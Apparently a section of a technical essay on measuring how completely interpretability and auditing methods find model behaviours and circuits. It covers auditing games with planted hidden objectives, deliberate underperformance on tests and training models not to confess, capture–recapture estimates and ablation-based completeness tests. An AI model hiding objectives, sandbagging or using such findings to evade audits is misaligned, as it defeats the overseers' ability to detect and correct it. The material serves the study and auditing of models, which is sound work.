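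No single method helped people choose correctly more than 50% of the time, and none worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole image. Guessing among the eight options would be right 12.5% of the time. If people who don't recognise the trigger guess at random, a score of 50% means about 43% recognised it, since 0.43 + 0.57/8 = 0.50. Picking from a list is also easier than naming a trigger without help. The study had 1,000 participants but only 12 trojans, so its estimate of how well people find those trojans is much more precise than any estimate it gives for other trojans.

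### Auditing language models

In an auditing game, investigators try to discover what someone has planted in a language model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which three of four teams found a hidden objective. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the teams' success rate is 19% to 99%. That interval applies only to other teams examining the same model, because the game had only one planted objective. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used ten models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. They say they can't estimate detection rates because they had only one team of investigators.

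AuditBench replaces the human teams with a language-model agent, which can repeat the game many times. It has 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B twice, once with example conversations and once with documents describing the behaviour. They then used two methods to train each of these models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

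The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates a model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Another language model counts the run as a success if any guess is right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

| Tool available to the agent | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations run by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
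| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Another model writes many openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Another model sets up conversations in which the target writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Another model writes many plain texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. The easiest type had learned its behaviour from documents, while the hardest had learned it from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Tools that read or change activations helped somewhat on the easiest type, but on average they made the agent worse on models with stronger training against confessing.

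Each configuration has 896 runs (56 × 16) but covers only 14 behaviours, and some are much easier to find than others. With ordinary chat, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and excessive deference to users in 17 of 64. If the 14 detection rates had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, a 95% interval for the average over similar behaviours would extend about 20 points either way, and running the agent more times would not narrow it.

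Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier, because nine can be wrong without penalty, so the evaluator needs the unplanted copies in step 2. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) gave a different auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, samples of answers from a Llama-70B model with nothing planted. When the prompt asked the model directly, the auditor correctly concluded that there was no hidden behaviour in only 8% of samples. With two other prompts, this rose to 49% and 53%. The auditor usually claimed that the model was trying to keep users engaged, a vague description that could fit most chat models. An auditor that makes this claim about every model might still get credit on a model planted with a wish for users to become attached to it.

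### Whether planted behaviours are easier to find

Many planted behaviours are probably easier to find than natural ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models with extra training on narrow topics. They ran each model and its original version on random web text, averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens, and translated the result into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words were about cooking, although the text was not. An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models.

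Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting to something all the training examples shared. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the trace, though it sometimes also weakened the planted behaviour. A natural behaviour that emerged from varied training data may leave no such trace, and an investigator often has no original version of the model to compare with.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools on natural behaviours. All three read activations and had helped investigators in earlier auditing games. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when the function's parameters were named "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min". An agent had to predict whether edits like this would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools helped the agent predict better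 than it did from reading the conversation alone.

Karvonen and colleagues explain that a planted behaviour often shows up as a concept one would not expect in the activations, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differ. Predicting the effect of an edit requires knowing what causes the behaviour, while an auditor can often succeed just by noticing an odd topic. The result is therefore weaker evidence than testing both kinds of behaviour with the same task would provide.

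How a behaviour is planted can matter as much as the behaviour itself. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, in two small language models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also trained fresh models on answers from the models with quirks, which passed the quirks on without the original training data.

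An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on the directly trained models but only 16.3% of the time on the fresh ones. If an investigator finds eight natural behaviours in a model and all of them are real, dividing eight by the first rate gives an estimated total of about 20, and dividing by the second gives about 50, but neither rate is known to apply to natural behaviours.

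Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. AuditBench trained models not to confess for this purpose, and damage to the model may have the same effect. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of the models with planted quirks. The logit lens revealed the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. The correlation doesn't show that the damage hid the quirks, but an evaluator can't assume that the detection rate for planted behaviours is an upper limit for natural ones. It is better to plant each behaviour in several ways and report the detection rate for each.

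### Overlap between independent searches

An evaluator can also estimate how much is missing without planting anything, by comparing what two methods find. This approach, called capture–recapture, comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them, releases them, and later makes a second catch. If 40% of the second catch have marks, the biologist probably marked about 40% of all the fish.

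Suppose one method finds 40 real parts of a mechanism, another finds 30, and 20 parts are in both sets. If the methods are independent, the first should find the same share of all the parts as it does of the second method's parts. It found 20 of those 30, so

40/N = 20/30, which gives N = 40 × 30/20 = 60.

The Lincoln–Petersen estimator of the total number of parts is N = n₁n₂/m, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each method found and m is the number both found. With n₁ = 40, n₂ = 30 and m = 20, the estimated total is 60. The first method's estimated sensitivity is therefore 40/60, or 67%, and the second's is 30/60, or 50%. Together they found 50 different parts, so an estimated 10 are still missing.

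*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) lists other uses of capture–recapture, such as estimating how many faults remain in a large program. Capture–recapture isn't an established way to evaluate interpretability methods, so using it for circuits is a suggestion borrowed from other fields. The most similar work may be *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which uses this type of estimate to judge how much a repeated search with language models has missed so far.

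The estimate's accuracy depends on the methods finding parts independently, but methods often find the same easy parts. Suppose the mechanism has 100 parts, of which 40 are easy to find and 60 are hard.

| | Easy parts (40) | Hard parts (60) | All parts (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First method finds | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Second method finds | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Expected overlap | 19.2 | 0.8 | 20 |

Within each group the methods are independent. For example, the first method finds 80% of the easy parts, so it is expected to find 19.2 of the 24 easy parts that the second method finds. Across both groups, the first method again finds 40 parts, the second finds 30, and 20 are found by both, so the estimated total is still 60 parts instead of 100. The first method's sensitivity therefore appears to be 67% when it is actually 40%. The usual 95% interval for these counts runs from about 50 to 70 and misses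 the true total, because it accounts for chance but not for the dependence between the methods when the groups are combined.

The size of the error depends on how closely the methods agree about what is easy. If p₁ and p₂ are the methods' average chances of finding a part, and c is the covariance of those chances across parts, then

estimated N ≈ true N × p₁p₂/(p₁p₂ + c).

Here p₁p₂ is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and c is 0.08, so the estimate is 100 × 0.12/0.20 = 60. The covariance is positive whenever the parts that are easier for one method also tend to be easier for the other, and then the estimated total is too low and both estimated sensitivities are too high.

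The extreme case is a part that neither method can find. In the IOI circuit, two methods that look only for heads that normally help the right answer would miss the two negative name movers and the eight backup name movers. Even if the methods were independent on the other 16 heads, the estimated total would be about 16 instead of 26. A method that found 12 of those 16 would appear to have a sensitivity of 75%, although its true sensitivity is 46%.

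Estimating the easy and hard parts separately would fix the bias in the table, since 32 × 24/19.2 = 40 and 8 × 6/0.8 = 60. But the evaluator would need to sort the parts without knowing which ones are missing, and the overlap among the hard parts would usually be zero or one. The estimate for the hard parts would be 48 with an overlap of one and undefined with an overlap of zero.

The total can also be too high. Chen and colleagues found two IOI circuits, but they penalised the second search for reusing edges from the first, so the searches were far from independent. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, which would imply a full circuit of about 15,500 edges, or roughly half the model. The calculation also assumes that both circuits are samples of one mechanism, which may be false.

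False claims cause errors too, so the evaluator should remove them first. If each method in the original example also made 10 false claims, none of them shared, the estimate would be 50 × 40/20 = 100 parts instead of 60. Both methods must also search the whole model. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) makes a similar point about databases of facts, where sampling the entries can't show how much of the world the database omits.

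With more than two searches, the evaluator can use Chao's 1984 estimate. If f₁ parts turned up in exactly one search and f₂ in exactly two, the number still unseen is at least about f₁²/(2f₂). For example, if 12 parts turned up once and 8 turned up twice, the estimate is 144/16, or 9 missing parts. *Articulation Upper Bounds* warns that such an estimate covers only what the same sampling process could still find. Running ACDC a hundred times with the logit difference as its metric would give a precise estimate that still leaves out the negative name movers.

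Using two very different techniques makes independence more likely, but *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021), a paper on counting cases of disease, notes that independence is hard to check with data. When both methods favour large effects, positive dependence is the more likely problem, so it is reasonable to treat the estimated total as a lower limit and the sensitivities as upper limits.

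### Removing the claimed circuit

A completeness test checks for missing parts of a circuit through their effect on behaviour. If a circuit contains everything the model uses for a task, removing it should make the model fail at that task. If the model still succeeds, something outside the circuit can perform the task.

The IOI study used a more general version, which was described earlier in outline. Let M be the model, C the circuit, K some of the circuit's heads, and F the average logit difference. The test calculates

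|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

for different choices of K. When K is the whole circuit, nothing is left of C, so the difference depends on how well the rest of the model does the task. Smaller choices of K are more informative about what is missing. Suppose a claimed circuit has the three name movers but none of the backups. Without the name movers, it has no heads left to copy the name, so its score should be close to zero. The full model's score falls by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4. The difference of about 3.4 shows that the circuit lacks something that can take over from the name movers.

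Backup components can also make the test misleading. Suppose name movers normally add 3.0 to the right answer's score and backups add 0.5, but the backups add 3.3 when the name movers are removed.

| | Name movers | Backups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Name movers removed | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Name movers removed, backups held at their normal output | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

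The name movers supplied 86% of the score in the normal run, yet 94% of the score survives their removal because the backups compensate. From that result alone, an evaluator might conclude that a circuit with only the name movers has missed nearly everything. When the backups are held at their normal output, they can't compensate, and only 14% of the score survives. Both results are correct, but the ordinary test measures what the model can do without the claimed parts, while the test with the backups held fixed measures what the other parts normally contribute. If an evaluator adds every component that takes over after a removal, the circuit may include many parts that rarely matter in normal use.

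The opposite mistake is to treat a failed task as proof that the circuit is complete. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) argue that sampling K at random is unreliable. They instead remove the whole circuit by setting its parts to zero, then measure the accuracy of what is left. The table gives their results on IOI, where guessing between the two names gives 50%. Their own method, DiscoGP, learns which edges to keep and, in one version, which weights.

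| Method | Accuracy of the circuit alone | Accuracy of the model without the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| HISP | 99.2% | 57.8% |
| SP, which selects weights | 98.4% | 50.0% |
| DiscoGP, edges only | 100% | 57.5% |
| DiscoGP, weights and edges | 100% | 49.2% |

ACDC's circuit passes the removal test, since the model does no better than guessing without it. But the circuit alone also does no better than guessing, so it must lack something the task needs, at least when everything else is set to zero. A circuit can pass the removal test despite being incomplete because removing any essential part breaks the behaviour. For example, setting the first MLP layer to zero would probably break IOI, so a claim that listed only that layer could pass while missing every attention head. An evaluator should therefore test both the circuit alone and the model without it, and compare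 removing the circuit with removing random parts of the same size.

Yu and colleagues write in their abstract that models still perform adequately after the removal of circuits found by patching. That isn't true of ACDC's circuit on IOI. On a test of grammatical agreement, though, the model kept an accuracy of 54.6% without ACDC's circuit, compared with 26.0% without the circuit from the full version of DiscoGP. Yu and colleagues also trained DiscoGP to make the rest of the model fail. Its low scores in the last column show that this training worked, but they are weaker evidence of completeness than the same scores from a method that wasn't trained to produce them.

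The replacement values also matter. Yu and colleagues object to patching because the replacement activations are nearly the same as the originals. On IOI, the two had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 when the replacements came from another prompt of the same type. But those prompts differ only in their names, so a small change in the activations may be enough to remove the relevant information. Replacing activations with zeros removes everything an edge carries, including signals that other tasks and components need, so it can break the behaviour even when the circuit is incomplete.

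A completeness test also can't measure sensitivity. If 40% of the score survives, the missing parts could be one head or fifty. The test shows that something is missing, and the evaluator then has to search for it.

### How biologists estimate the number of protein interactions

Biologists who map which proteins bind to each other have a similar problem. They know relatively few interactions for certain, each laboratory test (or assay) misses most real ones, and they want to know how many exist in total. In 2009, Venkatesan and colleagues published a framework in *Nature Methods* for estimating this total using two small reference sets. The positive set has fewer than 100 well-documented interactions, and the random set has randomly chosen protein pairs, nearly all of which don't interact.

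The following numbers are invented to show how the method works. Suppose a large screen reports 1,000 interactions.

1. Run a second assay on both reference sets. It detects 30% of the positive set and 2% of the random set.
2. Run the same assay on a sample of the 1,000 reported pairs. It detects 23%.
3. Estimate the screen's precision as (23 − 2)/(30 − 2) = 75%, so about 750 of the pairs are real.
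4. Run the screen's own assay on the positive set. It detects 25%.
5. Repeat part of the screen to see how much one pass overlooks. Suppose one pass finds 60% of what the assay can detect.
6. Divide by everything that limited the screen. If it covered half of all possible pairs, the total is 750/(0.25 × 0.60 × 0.50) = 10,000 interactions.

Step 3 uses the same formula as the correction for a fallible judge. The second assay misses 70% of known interactions but is still useful because the reference sets show how often it misses them. Venkatesan and colleagues used this approach to estimate that human proteins have about 130,000 direct interactions, most of which nobody had mapped.

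A small positive set makes the total uncertain. If the 25% in step 4 came from 100 pairs, its 95% Wilson interval is 18% to 34%, and the total could be from about 7,300 to 14,200. The well-documented pairs may also be easier to detect than the rest. If the assay detects only 15% of all interactions, the total is about 16,700.

An evaluator could do the same for circuits, with a fixed set of well-tested edges and a random set from the same model. The random set would need more care, because real edges are more common than interacting protein pairs. Fewer than one in a thousand random pairs of human proteins interact, but the IOI reference lists about 3% of the edges in its graph, so a random set of 100 edges would include about three listed ones. The evaluator would also need to run every discovery method and test, including those that do badly, on the same two sets to know how much each misses.
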